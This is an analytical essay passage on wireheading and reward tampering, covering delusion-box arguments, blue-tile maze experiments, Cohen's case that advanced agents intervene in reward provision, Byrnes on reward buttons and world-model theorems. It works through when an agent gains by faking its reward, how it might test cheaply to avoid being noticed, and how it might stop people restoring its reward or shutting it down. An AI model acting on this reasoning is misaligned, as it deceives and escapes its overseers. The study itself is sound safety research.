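Hibbard restates the two limits with "at least" and "at most" instead of "more than" and "less than". This covers the case where a failed attempt earns exactly nothing, and it leaves the threshold unchanged.

| Average honest reward | Gain per step if the box exists | Probability at which the agent must use the box | The same, as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 to 1 |
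| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

A high reward for honest work raises the threshold because it leaves the agent less to gain from the box. If honest work earns an average of 0.99 per step, the box can add only 0.01 per step, while sending a program to a box that doesn't exist could lose the agent a full reward of 1. The agent needs odds of 100 to 1 that the box exists before trying it is sure to be worthwhile. Designers can therefore delay the agent's use of the box by rewarding honest work well, but the threshold stays below 1 as long as that reward is less than the maximum, so a sufficiently confident agent will still use the box.

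These thresholds are upper limits, and an agent may start using the box at a much lower probability. They come from comparing using the box throughout with never using it, but a real planner can try it once and go back to work if nothing happens. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left. Honest work yields a reward of 0.9 per step if there is a box and 1 if there isn't, and a failed attempt loses one step's reward but shows that there is no box. If *P* is the probability of a box, the expected reward is 100*P* + 99(1 − *P*) for trying it and 90*P* + 100(1 − *P*) for never trying it. Trying is better once *P* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, compared with 91% in the table.

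Once the box supplies a constant reward of 1, the agent has no preference among ordinary actions, because it gets the same reward for sweeping the floor, flooding it or standing still. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties alphabetically, so the robot would do whatever came first in its list of actions. It could still see, since it has no need to alter the camera image. Ring and Orseau compare this behavior to human drug use, but point out that the agent, unlike a drug user, can still reason and receive information about the world.

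### Goals and predictions

According to Statement 2, the goal-seeking agent will also use the box, and it may need very little confidence to do so. Suppose its goal is to receive one image of a spotless floor. Sweeping would take eight steps, but the box can supply the image in one. Since the value of reaching the goal halves with each step, using the box is worth at least *P*(DB) × 2⁻¹ and sweeping is worth at most 2⁻⁸. The agent will therefore use the box if *P*(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. More generally, if doing the task takes $\ell$ actions and *n* observations are enough to satisfy the goal, the threshold is $2^{n-\ell}$. When doing the task is as quick as faking it, the threshold is 1, and the argument no longer implies that the agent will use the box.

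In Statement 3, Ring and Orseau extend the result to an agent whose only goal is to predict its inputs. Such an agent makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes in learning an environment *q*, because each wrong prediction rules out programs that hold at least half of the remaining probability. If the true program has a prior probability of 1/1024, the agent makes about ten mistakes before learning the environment. But all the programs with a delusion box might have a combined prior of 1/8, so the agent would need only about three mistakes to infer that it has a box. It can then set the box to output only zeros, predict zeros forever, and avoid the other seven mistakes.

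Both agents have to replace their observations to achieve their goals, so they stop observing the world, while the reinforcement learner has to change only its reward signal. The prediction-seeker is perhaps the more surprising of the two. It can reach perfect accuracy by replacing its observations with ones it can predict, though a designer might hope that rewarding accurate predictions would make it study its surroundings closely.

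### Why the knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make the prior probability of its history as low as possible, so it tries to rule out as many programs as it can. Suppose eight equally likely programs remain, all with a delusion box and each with a spill in a different room. If the agent tells the box to show it a blank image, all eight programs predict a blank image, so the agent rules out none of them. If it looks through a window into four of the rooms, it rules out four programs whether or not it sees the spill.

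The general argument has the same form. Programs that differ only in what happens behind the box make the same predictions about a faked observation, because the agent wrote the fake itself. Using the box can never reduce the probability of the agent's history below the combined probability of all the programs that have a box, but observing the inner environment can bring it down toward the prior of the true program alone. Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box." It may still use the box occasionally, and an agent that wasn't sure whether it had one would learn something by trying it. The argument covers only a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, though Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

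The box can give the other three agents exactly the inputs they value, but it can't do this for the knowledge-seeker, because that agent values inputs it could not have predicted and it can predict whatever it has programmed the box to produce.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But this kind of agent seeks entropy, meaning inputs that are hard to predict, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that noise distracts it in environments with randomness. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, demonstrated this with small, computable relatives of AIXI that move around a grid of tiles. Two entropy-seeking agents fixated on a source of noise and stopped exploring. A third agent, whose utility was the change in its own uncertainty about the world, explored normally.

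The same weakness limits Statement 4. If the box could draw on a true source of random numbers, an entropy-seeking agent would have a reason to use it, because the box could supply endless inputs that the agent could not predict. An agent that valued only what it learned about the world would gain nothing from these inputs once it recognized them as noise.

A knowledge-seeking robot would have no particular reason to clean the floor. Hibbard objects that these agents have very specialized aims, whereas designers need a way to stop self-delusion in agents built for many purposes. He intended his model-based utility functions to meet that need.

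### What the reinforcement learner knows

The reinforcement learner starts with a set of possible actions and is not told what they do. Ring and Orseau say in a footnote that it does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Suppose each action is a string of 40 bits, of which the first 20 happen to be the program for the box. The agent might discover that it gets a reward of 1 whenever the first 20 bits are a particular sequence, regardless of the other 20. To exploit the box, it needs only a program that predicts this pattern. It does not need a concept of a box, or any idea that its inputs come from a building and are altered on the way.

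This is close to the simplest possible channel model, and it doesn't describe the calculation that selects the strings. The inner environment receives only the ordinary part of each action, and the box runs only the program that the agent sends it, so neither contains that calculation. The second half of the paper places the agent's code in the inner environment, where it can be damaged, but Statements 1 to 4 come before that change.

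There is also no problem of self-location, because the construction has one agent and one box.

A critic could still find traces of a self-model in the equations, since the agent is in some sense predicting how it will think. When it evaluates a history, it assumes that it will choose the best available action at every later step, and it takes into account what it will have learned by then. The software that Aslanides built does this explicitly. Its planner simulates a sequence of actions, updates the agent's beliefs after each simulated percept, and then restores the old beliefs before simulating the next sequence.

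But it has not learned any of this from evidence and cannot revise it. The prediction can also be wrong. The knowledge-seeking agent cares about a single moment, *m* steps ahead. When it plans today, its equations assume that tomorrow's choice will serve the same moment. But tomorrow the agent will aim one step further into the future and may abandon the plan, which its beliefs give it no way to anticipate.

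The reinforcement learner does not need even this built-in assumption. If its horizon is so short that it cares only about the next reward, the terms for its later choices have no effect. The agent then compares an expected reward of at least *P*(DB) from using the box with the upper limit on its expected reward from leaving the box alone. The threshold is still $1/(2-\bar r)$, so Statement 1 holds for an agent that makes no predictions about its own future behaviour.

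### A machine that does know its own program

Ring and Orseau say in a one-sentence footnote that a Gödel machine's design would not prevent the agent from using the box. One might expect otherwise, because an agent that understood its own program could recognize that its reward was supposed to measure something in the world, and that a reward it had ordered for itself measured nothing. Ring and Orseau don't explain their claim, but the reason for it is clear from how the machine works.

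*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine with one of the most complete self-models of any agent design. Its axioms cover its own hardware, initial program, environment and utility function. One part of the program deals with the outside world while another searches for proofs. If the machine proves that a particular rewrite of its program would bring more utility than leaving it unchanged, it carries out the rewrite.

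The usual goal of a Gödel machine is to maximize the expected sum of its future reward inputs. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits in the machine's memory are both 1, and only external inputs can change those bits. A delusion box is external, so it could set both bits to 1 at every step. If the machine had accurate axioms about the box, it could in principle prove that using the box would bring more reward than working without it. Even without such a proof, the machine might use the box, because the part of its program that interacts with the world can start out as an ordinary reinforcement learner.

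Like other agents that judge the future by their current reward function, the machine would not adopt a bogus utility function that promised huge rewards, as Schmidhuber points out. But its current function already gives full reward for fake inputs. An agent with an excellent self-model can therefore still choose the delusion box, just as the reinforcement learner does without a self-model.

### From the box to a score file

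Ring and Orseau deliberately called their results "statements" and supported them with "arguments", not theorems with proofs. Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, although they look formal. He also strengthens them by observing that they don't depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities, so they would also apply to an agent that relied on the single most probable model of its world. The results therefore don't require AIXI's uncomputable sum over all programs.

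This depends on the agent having found the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that its estimate of *P*(DB) is "as high as needed." An agent that maximizes reward may not explore that much. Aslanides gave one agent a strong prior belief that the squares next to it were traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. By waiting in the corner, it lost only 1 point per step. There were no traps, but the agent never moved, so it never found out and never collected a positive reward. An agent with an equally strong belief that interfering with its inputs would lose it points might never try a delusion box right next to it.

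The box is also much easier to exploit than anything in a real building. The agent can rewrite the program at every step without penalty, and nobody can stop it. It can also keep doing its ordinary work, because each output includes both a program for the box and an ordinary action. A robot that types in a score with its arm has to stop sweeping to do so, and a person who sees it typing can change the password.

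Suppose we allow for this by saying that the box yields an average of *c* per step, where *c* is less than 1. The same derivation then gives a threshold of

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{1 + c - \bar r}$$

For a box that yields an average reward of 0.95, the threshold is 0.69 when honest work yields 0.5, and 0.95 when honest work yields 0.9. When honest work yields 0.99, the formula gives 1.04. No probability can exceed that, so the argument gives the agent no reason to use the box even if it is certain the box exists. A small imperfection in the channel can therefore remove the incentive for an agent that gets high reward from honest work, but it makes little difference to one that gets low reward.

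Later work moved the delusion closer to the physical world. In their model of value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter distinguish the inner reward $\check r$ from the reward that the agent observes:

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

The function $d_s$ plays the role of the box, but it is part of the state *s* of the environment. To change the function, the agent has to change the state, using the same kind of action it uses to move a chess piece, rather than send the box a program. For example, if the agent sets its reward sensor to always report 1, $d_s$ becomes a function that turns every inner reward into 1. Typing a 10 into the score file would have a similar effect for the cleaning robot, because the robot would receive a 10 whatever score the person had in mind. The robot can choose only among the delusions that its arm and its network connection can produce, and it has to find out what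 they are.

Statement 1 is strong evidence on the question of self-knowledge, because its derivation never uses a fact about the agent's program, even when the box is made less reliable. It is weak evidence about whether an agent could gain or keep control of a particular camera or file. Ring and Orseau regard the box as an abstraction of real shortcuts and think an intelligent agent will probably find some, but their construction assumes such a shortcut, so it isn't separate evidence for that prediction.

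### The blue tile

Aslanides also demonstrated the idea in AIXIjs, software that runs in a web browser. An agent in a small maze can move in four directions or stand still, and it observes only which of the neighbouring squares are walls. It loses a little reward with each move and more when it bumps into a wall, while a dispenser somewhere in the maze gives large rewards. The agent has a set of hypotheses about its environment, updates their probabilities as it moves, and plans by simulating many possible futures. Unlike AIXI, it considers only a limited set of mazes.

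Aslanides added a blue tile to this maze. If the agent steps on it, every later percept contains the largest reward the software can safely represent, roughly 10¹⁶. In the run that the thesis illustrates, the agent at first searched for the dispenser as normal. It could plan only six steps ahead, and once the blue tile came within that range, it stopped searching and headed straight for the tile. Afterwards, it had no incentive to do anything useful, because every action brought the same reward.

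The demonstration confirms that a computable planner will do what the equations prescribe, but it makes the choice easy. The fake reward is trillions of times larger than an honest one, whereas the delusion box can only raise a reward to the top of its normal range. The agent also doesn't need to discover what the tile does. According to Majha and colleagues, who extended the software, the agent knows the position of every cell except the dispenser from the beginning. In effect, it assigns probability 1 to the box's existence before it takes a step.

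Majha and colleagues tried four versions of the blue tile, in mazes from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares:

- The original tile, which replaced the reward signal with the maximum.
- A tile that changed the reward function so that every state earned the maximum.
- A tile that replaced the agent's observations, so that it seemed to be surrounded by gold wherever it went.
- A tile that changed the function producing those observations, so that every square looked like gold.

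The agents used all four kinds. Limited computing power sometimes made them miss the opportunity, but they took it consistently when the planning horizon was long enough. Majha and colleagues had predicted from causal diagrams that an agent would have an incentive to falsify its observations only if its reward was computed from them. If the environment supplies the reward separately, seeing fake gold doesn't increase it.

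They introduce wireheading with a cleaning agent that finds where its reward is stored in its own memory and edits the number. They say the agent could do this if it were sophisticated enough to inspect and modify itself, but their simulations don't require that sophistication. Two of the tiles represent changes to functions inside the agent, but the agent makes each change by walking to a tile, and its planner needs only the tile's location and what the agent will receive after stepping on it.

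## How an agent learns where its reward comes from

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agent was already confident it had a delusion box. A robot in a real building has only a record of its past actions, observations and rewards, and must work out from it what its reward depends on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself is what matters, and that this gives it a reason to intervene.

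### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is never wrong, so the designers don't have to worry about measuring the wrong thing. They point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody gives the agent a model of the world, so it has to learn which actions make the number go up.

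Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained this example in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. At least two models can explain the agent's past rewards. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera sees. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both models fit every past reward. More experience of the same kind, even a million steps of it, doesn't change the agent's relative confidence in the two models.

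An agent that believes the distal model will try to improve the world, while one that believes the proximal model will try to control what the camera sees, and improving the world is only one way to do that. The University of Oxford's research summary *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent whose camera detects smiles, which might glue a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera. Both models are about objects in the world, and neither describes how the agent chooses its actions.

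In the interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it can tell when information is worth its cost.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as vastly more plausible than the proximal model.
4. It can test the models cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would let it take over the world, and so secure its reward for good.
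6. If it can win a contest against less capable opponents, it probably will.

The first four lead the agent to a channel model. The last two concern whether it could stop people from interfering afterwards, which takes far more than a correct belief about a camera.

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game guessing what earns points and testing those guesses. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, so he doesn't regard it as inevitable. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless somebody makes a special effort to prevent this.

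### A sheet of paper

Suppose the box displays 0.4, and the agent holds a sheet of paper reading 0.9 between the box and the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, the proximal model predicts 0.9, and the agent receives 0.9.

How much this changes the agent's mind depends on where it started. Let the proximal model be 10 bits longer, because it has to mention a camera as well as a box. If each extra bit halves a model's weight, as it does for AIXI, the odds are 1 to 1,024 against the proximal model. Suppose also that each model allows for mishaps, giving a probability of 99% to the number it predicts and 1% to the other number. A reward of 0.9 is then 99 times as likely under the proximal model, so the agent multiplies its odds by 99. After *k* such tests, the odds in favour of the proximal model are

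$$\frac{99^k}{2^{10}}$$

| Tests | Odds for the proximal model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 to 10.3 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 9.6 to 1 | 90.5% |
| 3 | 948 to 1 | 99.9% |

Each test offsets about 6.6 bits of extra model length. Even a model 100 bits longer than its rival would overtake it after 16 tests, if the agent ran them.

The odds multiply like this only if the tests can't all mislead the agent for the same reason. For example, the number on the box might have jumped to 0.9 just as the sheet went up, and stayed there. The agent can guard against this by writing a different number on the second sheet.

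An accident could provide the same evidence. If a poster falls in front of the camera and the reward then matches a number on the poster, the agent has seen a case where the two models' predictions differ, without having arranged it. Designers therefore can't rule out the agent coming to believe the proximal model just by preventing it from experimenting.

The test favours the proximal model because a sheet of paper can change what the camera sees without changing the box, but the box can affect the reward only through the camera. If a reward differed from the number the camera saw, the cause would have to lie even closer to the agent, which would not make the box a more plausible source of the reward. Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute" the hypothesis that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself.

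The agent is right about the mechanism, because its reward does depend on the camera. It can predict the next reward without knowing its designers' intentions, under which a reward from a sheet of paper might not count.

### When testing isn't worthwhile

A chess program has little reason to suspect that its reward comes from anything but winning. In Hear This Idea, Cohen says that the third assumption probably fails here. "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a model in which a computer on Earth simulates a chess game and issues a reward when it registers a win. It is also hard to see how a program that can only move chess pieces could test the longer model.

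The distal model's advantage shrinks for agents that do a wider range of tasks. An agent that maintains computer networks needs to model cameras and cables anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. If the agent's model of the world already contains 1,024 things that reward might depend on, picking out any one of them, including the box, takes 10 bits. The distal model might then have no advantage.

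Whether a test is worthwhile also depends on how long the agent will be able to use what it learns. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and a sheet reading 1 would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is right. If it is wrong, a test costs the agent one step's reward. For simplicity, let a single test settle the question, and ignore the danger that somebody notices. With odds of 1 to 1,024 and *N* steps left, testing is worthwhile if

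$$0.4\,N > 1024 \times 0.6$$

which means more than 1,536 steps. At one reward every ten minutes, that is less than 11 days. The chess program would need about 2 × 10³⁰ steps if its proximal model were 100 bits longer. An agent that cared about only five steps would need to give the proximal model a probability of at least 23% before testing it.

Experiments can lose the agent a lot of reward, especially if people shut down an agent that they catch covering a camera. Cohen replies that a sufficiently clever agent can usually find an experiment that loses little. For example, a sheet that reads 0.41 instead of 0.40 would distinguish the models as well as a sheet with a high number, provided that the reward is precise enough, and would be less likely to attract attention. If a test lost a hundredth as much reward as in the calculation above, the agent would need only 16 steps to make it worthwhile.

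Some designers might deliberately build agents with short horizons. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types in replies and rewards. The agent tries to maximize only the current episode's reward, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door. Anything the agent causes outside would happen too late to affect that reward, so it has no reason to seek power there.

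The agent can still learn a channel model under this arrangement, because it learns from all its past episodes even though it cares about reward only in the present one. Cohen accepts in the interview that such an agent might also manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, which he considers bad but not disastrous. If a clock sets the end of the period whose rewards the agent cares about, designers also need to ask how long the agent would take to stop the clock.

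Unlike the paper-holding agent, the agent in the sealed room relies on its single most probable model when it acts for reward, instead of averaging over all its models. At odds of 1 to 1,024, it would act as if the distal model were certain. When it explores, a human mentor chooses its actions. Unless the mentor or an accident happened to create a situation where the two models predict different rewards, the agent would have no evidence against the distal one.

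### Telling the agent which rewards don't count

One of the interviewers suggested that the designers could cover the camera themselves a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards were false, for example by pressing a button each time. The distal model needs no change, but a simple proximal model no longer fits, because the camera has recorded numbers that were not the agent's true reward.

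Cohen replies that a slightly longer proximal model also fits, in which reward equals the number the camera records unless somebody has pressed the button. The agent has learned that a button press is an exception, but covering the camera with its own sheet of paper might not be. The revised model predicts that if the agent does this when nobody is there to press the button, its reward will be the number on the paper.

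The extra condition makes the proximal model less plausible at the start. If it added 20 bits, the agent would need about three more successful tests to make up the difference. Cohen thinks designers might add enough complexity this way that an agent would never take the proximal model seriously, and he would like somebody to try it. An extra 20 bits would multiply the number of steps needed to justify a test by about a million, but only if the agent weighs models by their length and nothing in its other work makes the longer model easy to express.

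### Camera, wire and memory cell

After the camera, a program reads the digits and sends a number down a wire, and the computer stores that number in a memory cell before the agent's algorithm uses it. An agent could form a model in which its reward depends on the camera image, the number on the wire or the number in the memory cell. It can't use the sheet of paper to tell which model is right, because changing the camera image also changes both numbers. To separate the models, the agent would have to interfere at a point after the camera.

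Suppose the box displays 0.4, and the agent introduces a 0.9 at a different point in each of three experiments. The models predict these rewards:

| Experiment | Box model | Camera model | Wire model | Memory-cell model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a sheet before the camera | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Change the number on the wire | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Change the number in the memory cell | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

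If the algorithm takes its reward from the memory cell, the agent receives 0.9 in all three experiments. Each result refutes a different model, so an agent that ran all three would conclude that the memory cell determines its reward.

The agent does not need to find out whether the camera, wire or memory-cell model is correct. If it can hold a sheet reading 1 in front of the camera, it will get full reward under any of the three, as long as the equipment works. It would have a reason to keep investigating if the wire or the cell were easier to reach or protect than the camera.

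An interviewer asked why an agent capable of defending its camera against a comet wouldn't alter its own code. Cohen answered that an agent with the camera model judges an action by what the camera will see, and that changing its code wouldn't improve what the camera sees. Once the agent was almost certain of maximum reward, it would also have a reason not to take its computer apart, since a mistake might leave it unable to act effectively.

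The answer works for an agent that has settled on the camera model, but not for one that takes the memory-cell model seriously, because under that model changing the cell would raise its reward directly. Cohen grants this, but adds that to keep getting the higher reward, the agent would also have to stop people from restoring the cell or switching off the computer.

The risk of a mistake also deters some agents much more than others. Suppose that changing the memory cell would secure a reward of 1 per step, but might break the computer and end all reward. An agent that already gets 0.999 per step by controlling the camera should try it only if the chance of a breakdown is below 0.1%. An agent that gets 0.6 by honest work, and can't reach the camera, should accept a risk of up to 40%. Cohen's argument from caution is therefore weak until the agent controls an outside link. If the cell were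 the easiest link to reach and nobody was watching, an agent might well start there.

Even so, the agent would be editing a stored number, not the code that selects its actions. It would need to know the memory cell's address and what happens when the number changes. That knowledge is still a channel model. Estimating the chance of a breakdown is harder, because the same computer runs the agent.

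Cohen is more convincing about changes to the agent's reasoning, such as deleting the hypothesis that its reward comes from the camera or erasing its memories of low rewards. No model that fits the agent's past experience would predict more reward from forgetting. Deleting a hypothesis that its observations haven't ruled out could greatly reduce its reward if the hypothesis was true.

### Wanting someone to press a button

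The interviewers also raised an objection from Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who argues that reward is not the optimization target. The training process uses reward to select behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the trained agent wants reward. Cohen replied that an agent that keeps meeting new video games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and that it can interfere with that observation.

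This shows that such an agent needs to track its score, but not that it would value a score it had faked. An agent that tries to do whatever would raise the score in honest play could also learn new games quickly, and it would have no reason to fake the score with a sheet of paper. Cohen would describe that agent as having a very strong initial bias toward one model of reward, which his third assumption excludes. The main question is whether training tends to produce a bias that strong.

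*Reward button alignment* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, considers agents that plan with a model of the world but judge their plans by a learned value function, an estimate of how good different situations are. The designers give reward by pressing a button on a wall when they are pleased. Byrnes expects the agent to end up wanting people to press the button, much as an animal comes to want an addictive drug.

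The agent must already understand the world fairly well, and it must see somebody press the button, perhaps on a video feed. The press is then a conspicuous event that reliably comes just before the reward, so the learning algorithm gives it the credit. Suppose each press moves the estimated value of a press 30% of the way from its current level toward the reward of 1:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(1 - V)$$

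The estimate starts at 0 and rises to 0.30 after one press, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. A few presses may therefore be enough, even though the game-playing program AlphaZero needed millions of rewards to become good at Go. Byrnes compares this with a person who eats one delicious meal at a restaurant and can then book a table and work out which bus to take.

Byrnes also says that telling the agent about the button isn't enough, because people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing that they exist. His agent could be convinced that the button produces reward and still not be drawn to it until it had experienced that reward, whereas AIXI would have a reason to press the button as soon as it was convinced.

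The difference affects how far down the chain an agent will go. Byrnes's agent may know that a wire runs from the button to its computer, but it judges a plan to short-circuit the wire by its current values. If those values favour pressed buttons, it might not want to carry out the plan. If it did, the reward would update its value function and could make it want to short-circuit the wire again. Byrnes says it is hard to predict how a learned value function will apply to situations the agent hasn't experienced. A powerful agent of this kind might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons connected to itself.

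Designers could hide the button, for example by pausing the agent after it sends an email, scoring the email, and delivering the reward as they restart it. The agent would see nothing between sending the email and receiving the reward, so it would attribute the reward to sending a good email. Byrnes still thinks this is a bad plan, because he expects the agent to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power. He bases his argument on how these algorithms work and on the comparison with people and drugs, not on an experiment with such an agent.

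### Whether capable agents must learn a channel model

Cohen and Byrnes assume that a capable agent will have a good model of its surroundings, and a series of theorems gives some support for this. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces these theorems back to the good-regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who argued in 1970 that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version for agents that cope with change. If an agent does nearly as well as possible under a family of interventions on the process that generates its data, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that process.

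For the cleaning robot, the interventions might include blocking the camera or moving the score file. A robot that still earned nearly as much reward as possible after any such change would have to know how its reward depended on the camera and the file. But if its designers never ask it to cope with a blocked camera, the theorem doesn't imply that it knows what a blocked camera would do. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions under mediation, where an action affects the outcome through something in between. Tampering has this form because the robot affects its reward through the file.

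Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that faces a wide range of goals instead of changing conditions. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to a given depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that anyone who observes which actions the agent chooses for different goals can reconstruct the probabilities of its actions' effects on the world.

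Their method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible tasks and observe which it picks. Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely the robot thinks it is to succeed when it tries to change the score file. In both tasks, the robot first turns left or right, then tries to change the file 100 times by typing in it. If it turns left, at most *k* attempts must succeed; if it turns right, more than *k* must succeed. A competent robot chooses the task it is more likely to complete. If it turns right for every *k* up to 96 and left from 97 onward, the researcher can infer that it puts its success rate at about 97%, without reading its internal states.

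For a transition with a true probability of *P*, the error in the reconstructed probability $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for a true probability of 97% is at most about 2.5 percentage points, which is easily small enough for the agent to know that typing in the file works.

The theorem's guarantee is less useful for rare events. The earlier robot with a photograph changed its choice between cheating and cleaning when the chance of discovery passed 0.38% per step. At the same depth, the theorem allows an error of 0.92 percentage points on a probability of 0.38%, so the reconstructed model could leave out discovery altogether. Reducing the error to 0.1 percentage points would take a depth of about 8,400. A capable agent might still know whether it could get away with tampering, but the theorem doesn't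 guarantee it.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent competent only at immediate goals needn't reveal anything about these probabilities. The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from competence alone, so a short-sighted agent may still have a model. The reinforcement learner with a delusion box, for example, has one by design, even if it plans only one step ahead.

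These results cover only part of the reward chain. The environment in the 2025 theorem has states, actions and transition probabilities, but no reward. If the state includes the contents of the score file, a sufficiently general agent must know how its actions change the file. It needn't know that the file determines its reward, which is the other half of a channel model. If the state also included the number at the robot's input port, the theorem would cover that half too. But the theorem would then apply only to robots that are good at goals such as "make the input port read 10," which excludes a robot that is good only at cleaning.

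The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and chooses its actions without randomness. But the cleaning robot may never see the person who scores it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that randomizes still has to learn about its environment, though the proof then requires δ to be below one half and the reconstructed model is less accurate. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

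In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires only that the agent do well on average across its tasks. He treats its predictions as bets, and shows that an agent that rarely makes bad bets must distinguish the situations in which different bets would win. If it can't observe everything, it needs a memory that works like a set of beliefs about what it can't see. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* examines an agent that isn't told which environment it is in and sees only its own history, so any knowledge of the environment has to be in its memory.

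These results make it more plausible that a robot that never sees its score file has a hidden model of the file, provided that its tasks require it to predict something the file affects. They don't show that the robot would use this model to plan an intervention, and they don't require it to have a self-model. The transition probabilities in the 2025 theorem describe what happens after a given action, so a robot could satisfy the theorem perfectly without any beliefs about how it chose that action.

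## Knowing which reward channel is one's own

A robot can know how every reward channel in a building works and still not know which one to interfere with. Suppose two identical robots clean the same hall, which has a red camera on one wall and a blue camera on another. Both have read an accurate manual that describes the two reward channels. A person in office 1 watches the red camera and types scores into file 1, and a script sends those scores to Robot 1. The blue camera, office 2 and file 2 do the same for Robot 2. But neither robot has a label on its body, so neither knows whether it is Robot 1 or Robot 2.

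Each robot receives a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work, and would receive 0.9 if a photograph of a clean floor hung in front of the camera that determines its score. If a robot has one photograph and doesn't know which robot it is, its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 whichever camera it covers. It has no reason to prefer either camera, but it has a reason to tamper because 0.75 is more than 0.6. With two photographs, it could cover both cameras and receive 0.9 without knowing which robot it is.

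Even the plan to cover both cameras depends on the robot believing that one of them determines its own reward. If it thought the manual described two other robots, it would have no reason to touch either camera. An agent can plan to raise its reward without much self-knowledge, but it has to connect some step in the reward process to the reward it receives.

### Finding out with one photograph

The robot can hang its photograph in front of the red camera and watch its own reward. If the reward rises to 0.9, it is Robot 1 and can leave the photograph there. If the reward stays at 0.6, it is Robot 2 and should move the photograph to the blue camera. A wrong first guess loses 0.3 and has a probability of one half, so not knowing which robot it is loses the robot 0.15 in total on average, however long it works. With twelve robots and twelve cameras, trying the cameras one at a time would take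 an average of 5.5 wrong guesses and lose 1.65.

This test distinguishes between two chains, unlike the sheet of paper in front of the camera, which separated links within one chain. The other robot can cause the test to give a wrong answer. Suppose Robot 1 covers the blue camera just as Robot 2 covers the red one. Both rewards rise, and each robot wrongly concludes that the camera it covered is its own. To guard against this, a robot can toss a coin at each step to decide whether the photograph should be up or down. If its reward follows the coin for ten steps, the chance that the other robot produced the same pattern by random tampering is 1 in 1,024.

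Both robots run the same program, so neither could have learned from it whether it was Robot 1 or Robot 2. In this case, a complete description of the program is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-location.

### The shopper, the campers and the two gods

Philosophers have studied this kind of ignorance in people. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Then he realized that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he fixed the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess."

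Words like "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls the "I" in this example essential because no description of him can replace it and still explain why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain it only if he also believed he was John Perry. For the robots, "Robot 1's reward depends on the red camera" is like the belief about the shopper with the torn sack. Adding Robot 1's serial number or date of manufacture to the manual wouldn't help a robot that couldn't tell whether these were its own.

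In a variation, Perry sees himself in a mirror and takes the reflection for somebody else. He now has a true belief about himself, that "he" is making a mess, but it makes him speed up to catch the man. A robot could make the same mistake with a security monitor. It might correctly work out that the robot on the screen is the one scored from the red camera, but have no reason to go near that camera because it doesn't realize that it is that robot.

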